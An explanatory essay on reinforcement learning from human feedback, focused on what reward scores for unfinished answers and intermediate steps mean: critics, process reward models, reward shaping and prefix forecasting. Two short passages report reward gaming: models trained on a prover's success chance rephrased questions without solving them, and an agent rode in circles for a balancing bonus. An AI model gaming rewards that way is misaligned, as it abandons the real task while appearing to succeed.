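# What human preferences mean for states that humans never evaluate

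## Finished outputs, partial states and the scores given to them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Usually, a person reads two finished answers to the same request and records which is better. Developers collect many such comparisons, fit a model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The comparisons are of finished work, such as a complete answer or a completed task.

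Much of the scoring in current AI systems concerns unfinished work. A search procedure ranks half-written answers to decide which to continue. A training algorithm scores every position in a text. Developers of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many actions, score the actions one by one. An unfinished text or task with such a score is called a partial state, and the part that exists so far is its prefix. People rarely compare partial states, so it is unclear what these scores mean and how they relate to the preferences people expressed about finished work.

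### How comparisons become scores

The usual interface shows an annotator two completions of one prompt, side by side. Annotators often answer on a graded scale, such as five points from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce that answer to a binary choice before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. In multi-turn conversations, they normally collect a preference only on the last turn. Both answers may be wrong, since the winner only has to beat the alternative. The opening of a completion can also sway the verdict out of proportion to its length, a bias on Lambert's list that matters for unfinished text. Human comparisons are expensive, and many teams use judgements from AI models instead.

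The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns binary choices into scores. It assigns each item $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, while scores of 1.0 and 0.2, a gap of 0.8, give about 0.69. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability, so 101.0 and 100.2 express the same preference as 1.0 and 0.2. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

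A reward model is a model that developers train on such preferences to output the score. They usually start from a language model and add a small layer that produces a single number at the last token (tokens are the words and word-pieces in which language models read and write). For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 0.8 above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.37. If it scores the chosen answer 0.8 below, the loss is about 1.17, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

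This loss uses only the score at the last token. The network can also produce a score at every earlier token, but standard training does nothing to make those scores meaningful, even if the model judges finished answers well. Nikulkov (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. A standard reward model built on a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters picked the preferred answer in 90.3% of test pairs when it scored both answers in full. When it used the scores from halfway through each answer, it picked the preferred one in 50.4% of pairs, which is no better than chance. The two largest models in the comparison reached 60.1% at the halfway point.

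Developers can train a process reward model to score each step or prefix instead of only the finished output. In the standard construction, as Lambert describes it in *Reward Modeling*, annotators mark each step in a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark from the prompt and the steps so far. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers use the same name for a model that predicts eventual success. Step scores can also be combined to judge a whole solution. *SCI-PRM* (2026), a process reward model for scientific questions that require tools, adds up the step scores of each candidate solution, subtracts a fixed penalty per step to discourage padding, and selects the candidate with the highest total.

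### Value and advantage

Take a half-written report. Its writer will finish it well with probability 0.3, and the finished report will then score 1.0. With probability 0.7 the writer will finish it poorly, for a score of 0.2. The expected final score is

$$0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, has standard terms for this kind of score. The definitions in the table follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, but describe the state in terms of text.

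| Term | Meaning | Formula | In the half-written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in which the agent acts; for text, the prompt and everything written so far | $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ | The assignment and the existing pages |
| Trajectory | The sequence of states and actions | $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ | The whole course of the writing |
| Policy | The rule that selects the next action, often with some randomness | $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | The writer's way of working |
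| Reward | A number for how good the current state or action is | $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ | Zero until the end, then 1.0 or 0.2 |
| Value | The expected total reward from a state onward, if policy $\pi$ continues | $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\sum_t r_t \mid s_0 = s]$ | 0.44 |
| Action value | The same expectation after one particular next action | $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\sum_t r_t \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a]$ | 0.68 for checking the figures |
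| Advantage | How much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state | $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ | 0.24 for checking the figures |

The last two entries need one more assumption about the writer. Suppose the writer either checks the figures next, with probability 0.25, or keeps writing without checking, with probability 0.75. The report ends well with probability 0.6 after a check and 0.2 otherwise, which averages to the original 0.3 when weighted by the probability of each move. The action value of checking is then 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and that of writing on is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Subtracting the value of the state, 0.44, gives advantages of +0.24 for checking and −0.08 for writing on.

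Researchers also define optimal versions of these quantities, which assume that the best possible policy chooses all the remaining actions. The optimal value of a state equals the action value of the best available action, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

A value depends on a continuation policy, meaning whoever or whatever will finish the work. If the same pages go to an editor who always finishes well, their value rises from 0.44 to 1.0. A robot that drops an object it had picked up has lost progress, but its expected return can stay high if it is likely to recover. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) makes this point in discussing how to test such scores.

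The word "value" can confuse newcomers. In discussions of AI alignment it often means a moral principle, but in the table it means only an expected sum of rewards. Lambert warns in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them. Whether an expected sum of rewards has any moral weight depends on where the rewards came from.

### Where partial states receive scores

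In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a form of beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel during generation and drops the weak ones. In the largest version, a language model writes 20 continuations at each step, each running to the next line break. A second language model, the judge, scores every partial answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. The five best unfinished answers go on to the next step.

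The judge, a language model, is instructed to estimate the probability that the partial answer can lead to a complete, high-quality one "if the same policy continues naturally from it". Under these instructions, a sound but incomplete answer may deserve a high score, while an error that is hard to recover from should bring a low one. This is nearly the textbook definition of value.

The results depended on which model generated the text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the search raised the average grade on medical questions from 26.4 to 52.3 out of 100. With an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, a single direct answer averaged 55.1, and the search averaged 54.8 at best.

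In reinforcement learning the scorer of partial states is the critic, a model that estimates the value of every prefix while the language model trains. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, describe the basic scheme. The language model writes a complete answer, which receives one reward $R$ at the end. Training then adjusts the critic so that its estimate at each prefix $h_t$ moves closer to $R$, and the language model's update uses the difference between the two:

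$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(h_t)$$

If the half-written report turns out well, the estimated advantage of the next token is 1.0 − 0.44 = 0.56, and training makes that token more likely in the same situation. If the report turns out badly, the estimated advantage is 0.2 − 0.44 = −0.24, and training makes the token less likely.

Many developers have replaced critics with methods such as GRPO, which compares an answer's reward with the average over several answers to the same prompt and applies the difference equally to every token. Venkatraman and colleagues argue for bringing critics back, because a critic can assign different credit to different parts of one answer. But using a critic means training a second model to estimate how well the current policy will do from a given prefix. As *TPPO* (2026) observes, the correct estimate changes whenever training changes the policy.

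Scores for intermediate steps are also useful for agents, because a task on the web or in a code base can take many actions, and a single verdict at the end gives little indication of which one went wrong. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a way to score each step without training a separate reward model. The method derives an optimal advantage function from a language model trained with reinforcement learning and its reference policy, the version it was compared against during training. This function scores each step and the trajectory as a whole. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts at a task, or to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. Other researchers, including Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) in *AgentPRM*, train a dedicated scorer for agent steps.

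### Four answers to one question

No person compares partial states in any of these three procedures. The judge in the beam search is a language model with a rubric, the critic learns from rewards for complete answers, and the agent scores come from comparing two policies.

People sometimes judge unfinished behaviour directly. In a common approach to reward learning, they choose between short fragments of behaviour without seeing what follows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain why such choices are hard to interpret. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, which makes eating them a terminal goal, something she wants for itself. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, which makes eating them an instrumental goal, something she wants for what it leads to. An assistant that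 guesses wrong will cook her the wrong dinners. In reinforcement learning terms, reward expresses her terminal goals, while value expresses the reward she can anticipate from here on. We can't tell from her choice alone whether reward or value guided it.

Researchers have interpreted an intermediate score, such as 0.44 for a half-written report, in four ways. It may be a training aid that makes learning or search more efficient but doesn't represent anyone's preference. It may be the expected final preference, a forecast of how people would judge the finished report, averaged over the ways the writer might finish it. If the score comes from people who looked at a fragment, it may mix what they want for its own sake with what they expect to happen next, and the two are hard to separate. Or it may apply a separate standard, such as whether the reasoning so far is correct. A flawless first half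 could then deserve full marks even though the writer will probably spoil the rest.

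## The view that intermediate scores are training aids, not preferences

The simplest of the four views is that an intermediate score is only a training aid. The first argument for it is that developers train reward models on comparisons of finished answers, which put no limits on the scores of unfinished ones.

### What comparisons of finished answers leave open

Some systems use a reward model to steer a language model while it writes, without retraining the language model. At each position the procedure takes a handful of likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and scores the resulting prefix. It then chooses the next token by combining that score with the token's probability under the language model:

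$$\text{score}(y^i) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) + \beta\, r(y^{1:i} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of the answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model influences the answer. One such method, ARGS, uses a reward model trained only on complete answers.

Theorem 1 of *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) states that such a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and still assign any real number to any prefix.

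The proof counts equations. Write the score of a text as the sum of contributions from its tokens:

$$r(y^{1:i} \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(y^j \mid x, y^{1:j-1})$$

Training fixes the score only for complete answers. If a three-token answer has a fitted score of 1.0, its three tokens' contributions must add up to 1.0, which is one equation in three unknowns. Contributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 satisfy it, and so do 50, −80 and 31. The first set gives the two prefixes scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and the second gives them 50 and −30. More data doesn't settle which is right, because even when two answers share an opening, each has its own last token, whose contribution can take whatever value makes the total correct.

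Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reward model scores every prefix zero and assigns the entire score at the last token. This model fits the preference data as well as any other, but it is useless for guiding writing because it adds zero to every candidate token's score until the end. The language model writes what it would have written anyway, apart from the final token.

The theorem concerns what the training objective permits. A real network uses the same weights to score prefixes and complete answers, and an answer cut off at the end of a sentence looks much like a short complete answer. The network's prefix scores could therefore be informative even though nothing in training required them to be.

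### How informative the scores are in practice

Intermediate scores mostly don't reflect human preferences. The low accuracy that Nikulkov found at the halfway point of an answer holds across seven standard reward models. Each was trained on the same public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held back for testing. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

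| Underlying language model | Both answers in full | First half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% |

The scores also change sharply from one token to the next, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Between two complete answers, a gap of that size would imply a 94% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, and most tokens in an answer can't matter that much.

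The first half of an answer usually contains enough information to tell which answer is better, but standard training had not taught the models to use it. When Nikulkov added training terms that tie the score at every token to the final score, the 32-billion-parameter model picked the preferred answer from first halves 88.9% of the time.

Rashid and colleagues ran a small check with 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people then chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. With ties removed, a standard reward model's preferences matched their choices on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, in order of length, and on 80% of the whole pairs. The percentages are very rough because there were so few pairs at each length, but they follow the same pattern.

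A result in *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each prompt in a large collection. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored each answer twice, once in full and once after its first 100 tokens. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81. If that correlation held among answers to the same prompt, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, the answer with the higher score at 100 tokens would also have the higher final score in about 80% of pairs.

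The two findings can both be true, because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts. Suppose the final score is the sum of a part that depends only on the prompt, with variance 4, and a part that depends on the answer, with variance 1. Suppose the prefix score consists of the same prompt part plus pure noise of variance 1. The correlation across the pool is then

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}} = 0.8$$

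and yet, among answers to any one prompt, the prefix score is worthless. Nikulkov's test compares answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's contribution cancels.

Short answers also raise the correlation. An answer of fewer than 100 tokens is its own prefix, so its two scores are identical, and Wang and colleagues note that these answers form a straight line in their plot. The two studies also used different reward models, and ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues used, may score prefixes better than Nikulkov's models do. Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM's prefix scores with its own final scores, whereas Nikulkov compared scores with recorded preferences. Nikulkov's figures are more relevant to a procedure that must choose between two openings of an answer to the same prompt.

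Wang and colleagues have better evidence that openings affect outcomes. When a stronger model wrote the start of an answer and a weaker model continued it, the finished answer scored noticeably higher, even when the stronger model wrote fewer than ten tokens. But a good opening can improve the ending even if a reward model can't identify the opening as good.

### Whether a good answer must have good prefixes

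Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, set out what a search procedure would need from its scores. They call the requirement score consistency. If one complete answer scores at least as high as another, then every prefix of the one must score at least as high as the prefix of the same length of the other:

$$r(x, y^1) \ge r(x, y^2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x, y^1_{<t}) \ge r(x, y^2_{<t}) \quad \text{for every } t$$

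A reward model with this property can provably guide a search to the answer it scores highest. At every step, the prefix of that answer scores at least as high as any rival prefix, so a search that always keeps the top candidate can follow it to the end.

Standard reward models fall far short of the requirement. On a dataset of conversations with preference labels, Xie and colleagues checked how often such a model scored the prefix of the preferred answer above the prefix of the rejected one. It did so in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Training on prefixes raised the 50-token figure only to about 65%.

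These low figures are only partly due to flaws in the reward models, because no informative score can satisfy strict score consistency. For example, an opening P might lead to an answer worth 0.9 or one worth 0.1, while an opening Q leads to an answer worth 0.5. P must score at least as high as Q because 0.9 beats 0.5, and Q must score at least as high as P because 0.5 beats 0.1. The two openings must therefore tie, and so must any two openings whose possible outcomes overlap in this way. With so many ties, the search finds the best answer only if it happens to break them correctly.

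Xie and colleagues also compared the reward models with two AI judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human readers. The reward models and the judges agreed on which prefix was better in more than 65% of pairs at every length tested. Yet after 5 tokens, the judges favoured the opening of the eventual winner in fewer than 45% of pairs. The prefix scores in this experiment therefore carried some information. They seem to have reflected how good an opening looks to a reader, which is a poor guide to which answer wins.

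This counts against the view that prefix scores are arbitrary. Rashid and colleagues report a similar result in passing. On their summarisation task, finished summaries had an average reward of 1.57 with ARGS and −0.11 with ordinary sampling, although the reward model ARGS used had never been trained on prefixes. Part of the gain may come from ARGS always taking the top-scoring token instead of sampling, but a reward model that scored every prefix zero could hardly have helped. Theorem 1 shows that preference data don't determine prefix scores, but what the network learned from other text still shapes them and can carry some information about quality.

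### Rewards that cancel out

The argument so far is only that nothing ties the scores of partial states to preferences. A positive argument, from reinforcement learning, is that developers can add arbitrary scores to partial states without changing what they are training for.

The idea is to reward each step by the change in some function of the state. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state and zero to every finished one. Then add to the ordinary reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the quantity

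$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. This is potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that it never changes which policy is best.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that starts in $s_0$ and finishes in $s_T$:

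$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The finished state has a potential of zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence this term because the starting state is set before it acts. Every trajectory from that state therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

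Suppose the writer of the half-written report from the previous section has three steps left. A careful writer ends with a report worth 1.0, and a hasty one with a report worth 0.2. Let the potential be something absurd, such as the number of semicolons in the text, but set it to zero for any finished report. There is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

| | Potential at the start and after each step | Added rewards | Sum of added rewards | Final reward | Total |
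|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful writer | 5, 2, 9, 0 | −3, +7, −9 | −5 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Hasty writer | 5, 8, 3, 0 | +3, −5, −3 | −5 | 0.2 | −4.8 |

After one step, the hasty writer has earned +3 and the careful writer −3. By the end, both have lost 5 points, and the careful writer is ahead by 0.8, as before. The scheme works even if nobody prefers semicolons, and the step scores are not judgements of the writing.

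Without the zero at the end, training would favour the hasty writer. If the finished reports kept their semicolon counts, say 4 for the careful writer and 12 for the hasty one, the totals would be 0.0 and 7.2.

A potential can still greatly affect how fast an agent learns. For a simple learner that keeps a table of action values, adding the shaping rewards leads to the same updates, given the same experiences, as raising the table's initial entries for each state by $\Phi(s)$. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and a poor guess doesn't change the best policy.

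Critics in language-model training have a similar role. The critic's estimate depends only on the prefix, so subtracting it from the final reward shifts the credit for every possible next token equally. A bad estimate makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that learns to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers add a reward for staying balanced, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do best by riding in circles and collecting the balancing reward. A potential-based reward doesn't allow this. Without discounting, a loop that returns to the same state earns zero added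 reward in total. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that were not potential-based.

Potentials also describe exactly how much freedom Theorem 1 leaves. If a reward model gives the whole score at the last token, we can choose any score for each prefix and set $\Phi$ of that prefix to the chosen score. Shaping with this $\Phi$ gives per-token rewards that sum to the chosen score at every prefix and to the original score at the end. So in text, assigning arbitrary scores to prefixes is the same operation as shaping with an arbitrary potential, up to a constant for each prompt.

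*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. If data is unlimited and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each trajectory's total reward, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to potential-based shaping, with the potential equal at all starting states, and up to the rewards of transitions that can never occur from a starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the converse of the telescoping sum. If two reward functions give proportional totals to every trajectory from a state, they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential-based shaping whose potential is zero in that state.

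The freedom disappears if people compare fragments. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition, because the potentials at the two ends of a fragment no longer cancel. This requires people to judge a fragment only by the reward inside it and ignore what comes next. In the earlier example of Alice's vegetables, an observer couldn't know whether this was true.

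### Scores chosen because they help

If intermediate scores are training aids, developers should choose them by how much they help training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to mathematical reasoning in *Rewarding Progress*. At the time, process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over models that scored the final answer alone. Setlur and colleagues argued that a step's score should serve "to indirectly maximize outcome-level" success, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the right answer. Many other researchers thought the score should measure whether the step was mathematically correct.

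Their scores come from process advantage verifiers. A second policy, the prover, takes over the solution before and after a given step, and the score of the step is the change in the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer. This is the step's advantage under the prover, $A^{\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the prover and $\pi$ the model in training. Training and search then use the sum

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

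Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

Including the advantage in the score helps a search that can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose a step from a promising partial solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a less promising one raises its chance by 0.20. A search that ranks by $Q^{\pi}$ alone may keep the harmful step because it started from a better position.

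The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the model in training is its own prover, the extra term adds nothing, because standard training methods already compute the model's own advantages. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so in both cases the change across a step is close to zero. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes $K$ attempts with the original model and keeps the best one. If the original model succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - q)^K$. Take two possible steps, after which the original model succeeds with probability 0.4 or 0.2:

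| Attempts by the prover | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 32 | Almost 1 | 0.999 | Less than 0.001 |

Four attempts separate the two steps best, and four was also the best setting for search in the experiments. A prover can be weaker than the model it helps. In searches with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both model sizes tested.

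The gains were large for 2024. Search with the new scores was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model. Reinforcement learning with them needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples and ended more than 6% more accurate.

These scores fit the training-aid view well. Replacing the prover changes the score of every step, even though the problem, solution and standard for a correct answer stay the same. If the scores reflected a preference about steps, it would be strange for the best scores to come from a weaker model's chances of success.

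*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores a step by how much it raises the log-probability that a language model assigns to the correct final answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong one, it scores $\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. This takes less work than earlier training aids because no person has to judge the steps and no prover has to finish the solution.

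Lee and colleagues trained process reward models on several kinds of labels and tested them on PRMBench, a benchmark for judging reasoning steps. Models trained on labels based on the plain success rate of continuations scored 38.8, those trained on process advantage labels scored 49.6, and those trained on the new labels scored 58.8. Compared with the success-rate labels, the process advantage labels took 2.4 times as many generated tokens, and the new labels took about a fiftieth as many.

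### When a score is not neutral

The telescoping argument guarantees that added rewards leave the best policy unchanged only when training counts all of them from each step onward. Practical methods can easily depart from this condition, as process advantage verifiers do. In text, a step's advantage under the prover is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before, so it is a difference of potentials. The sum of these advantages over a whole solution equals the correctness of the final answer minus the prover's initial chance of success. If training used this full sum, it would only give more weight to correctness.

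But the update that Setlur and colleagues use scores each step using only its own advantage and leaves out the later advantages that would cancel it. Suppose the trained model has a 0.5 chance of success after step A and a 0.4 chance after step B, and the prover advantages are −0.1 for A and +0.2 for B. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and B scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours B even though the model is more likely to succeed after A. Setlur and colleagues' theory accounts for this danger, because the improvement it guarantees grows when the prover clearly separates the model's possible steps and shrinks when the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the model's own. In practice, when they rewarded each step according to a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

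Search has even less protection, because it discards candidates before the later terms can cancel. In the semicolon example, a search that keeps only the candidate with the higher potential after the first step keeps the hasty writer, whose potential is 8 rather than 2, and ends with a report worth 0.2. A potential that is harmless in training can therefore decide the outcome of a search. Prefix scores used to prune unfinished answers need to be informative about how those answers will turn out.

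Developers can get such scores by fitting them to preference data, but a fitted score has a meaning of its own. To repair the problem they had identified, Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on prefixes, and gave each prefix the label of the complete answer it came from. They concede that people would find prefixes hard to compare directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they prove, the result satisfies

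$$\sigma\big(r(p_1) - r(p_2)\big) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, p_1, p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are prefixes of the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. The gap between the two scores gives the probability that people will prefer the finished answer that grew from $p_1$. On the summarisation task, steering with this model raised the average reward to 2.36, from 1.57 with ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those from ARGS in 73% of comparisons. A model that scores every prefix zero fails this equation unless the prefixes carry no information about which answer wins, so the scores are no longer arbitrary. They are forecasts of what people will prefer, and they can be wrong.

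## The view that an intermediate score is the expected final preference

On this view, the score of a partial state is a forecast. It is the average of the final scores the state can lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. The half-written report scores 0.44 because it ends at 1.0 three times in ten and at 0.2 otherwise. For a reward model, the requirement is

$$r(y^{1:k} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y \mid x) \;\big|\; x, y^{1:k} \big]$$

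where $y^{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer and the average runs over all the ways of finishing it.

Nikulkov argues for this reading with two qualifications. First, the model would ideally predict people's true judgement of the finished answer, but nobody observes that directly, so the model's own final score is used instead. Second, the prediction is about how the finished answer will turn out, which can differ from how good the prefix is in itself, so a clumsy opening that writers usually recover from should get a high score.

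### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose a model must give the half-written report a single number $f$, and training penalises the squared distance between $f$ and the final score. The average penalty is

$$0.3\,(1.0 - f)^2 + 0.7\,(0.2 - f)^2$$

The derivative is zero at $f = 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, the expected final score. The same holds for any final score $Z$. Write $m$ for its average given the prefix. Then

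$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z - f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - m)^2\big] + (m - f)^2$$

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, $2(m - f)\,\mathbb{E}[Z - m]$, which vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right, 0.1344 here, is the unavoidable error from not knowing the ending. The second term is zero only if $f = m$.

If training penalised the absolute distance instead, the best answer would be the median, and the half-written report would score 0.2. The score is therefore an average because of the choice of loss. Whether people's preferences also give a reason to use an average is a separate question.

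### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Nikulkov's method keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and adds two terms. Let $r_k$ be the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ the score after the last token. The first added term, lookahead consistency, compares every intermediate score with the final one:

$$L_{\text{LA}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \text{SG}[r_K]\big)^2$$

SG (stop-gradient) means that training treats the number in brackets as fixed, so the early scores move towards the final score and not the reverse. By the argument above, the best value for $r_k$ is the average final score given the first $k$ tokens.

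The second added term, smoothness, compares each score with the next:

$$L_{\text{sm}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - \text{SG}[r_k]\big)^2$$

This also leads to the expected final score, working backwards from the end. The score just before the last token comes to equal the average final score, the score before that the average of those averages, and so on. In the half-written report, the writer checks the figures with probability 0.25, which leads to a state worth 0.68, and otherwise reaches a state worth 0.36. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.44, the same as before, although this calculation uses only the scores one step ahead.

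An intermediate score that equals the expected final preference has no predictable drift. If a reader could tell from the text so far that the score was about to rise, it should already have risen.

The lookahead consistency and smoothness terms match the two standard ways of training a critic. Monte Carlo learning moves the critic's estimate towards the reward that the finished answer received, while temporal-difference learning moves it towards the critic's own estimate one step later. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, lookahead consistency is the Monte Carlo loss with the model's own final score as the reward, and smoothness is the temporal-difference loss. Monte Carlo targets are noisier because they depend on how one particular answer ended, but temporal-difference targets carry over any error in the next estimate. Nikulkov uses both terms, with weights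 of 0.01 for lookahead consistency and 0.1 for smoothness.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) had sought a similar property less directly in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model to represent each point in a preferred answer similarly to later points in that answer and differently from points in a rejected one. On mathematics problems, the model got steadily better at telling correct from incorrect solutions as it received more of each solution, while a standard reward model's performance was erratic. But the learned representations approximate an action value only up to an unknown multiple, so they don't give an average in the units of the final score.

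### How well the forecasts work

The table shows how often Nikulkov's models picked the preferred answer in test pairs. For comparison, it includes ImplicitPRM, an earlier method that scores text by how much more likely the text is under a trained language model than under a reference model.

| Underlying language model | Temporally coherent, first halves | Temporally coherent, full answers | ImplicitPRM, first halves | ImplicitPRM, full answers |
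|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.6% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.1% | 89.7% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.3% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7% | 92.5% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.7% | 93.6% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.9% | 93.6% | 78.3% | 82.6% |

Accuracy on full answers stays within a percentage point of the standard reward models. The quality of the forecasts depends heavily on model size. At 1.7 billion parameters the added terms barely help, and ImplicitPRM does much better on the first halves of answers. Giving the added terms too much weight also lowers accuracy. With lookahead consistency alone at a weight of 1.0, the Llama model's accuracy on full answers fell from 92.6% to 72.8%.

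Individual scores are also easier to interpret. One answer to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The temporally coherent score fell sharply at that token and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

ProcessBench is a harder test, in which a model must find the first error, if there is one, in worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, and it averaged 44.9. The best ImplicitPRM model averaged 43.2, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step averaged 78.3. Size explains little of the gap, since a step-labelled model with 7 billion parameters reached 73.5. However, step labels don't guarantee a good result, since two step-labelled models with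 8 billion parameters scored below 30.

Part of the gap may arise because a forecast drops at an error only if the error is likely to make the final answer wrong, whereas ProcessBench counts every first error.

### When someone else finishes the answer

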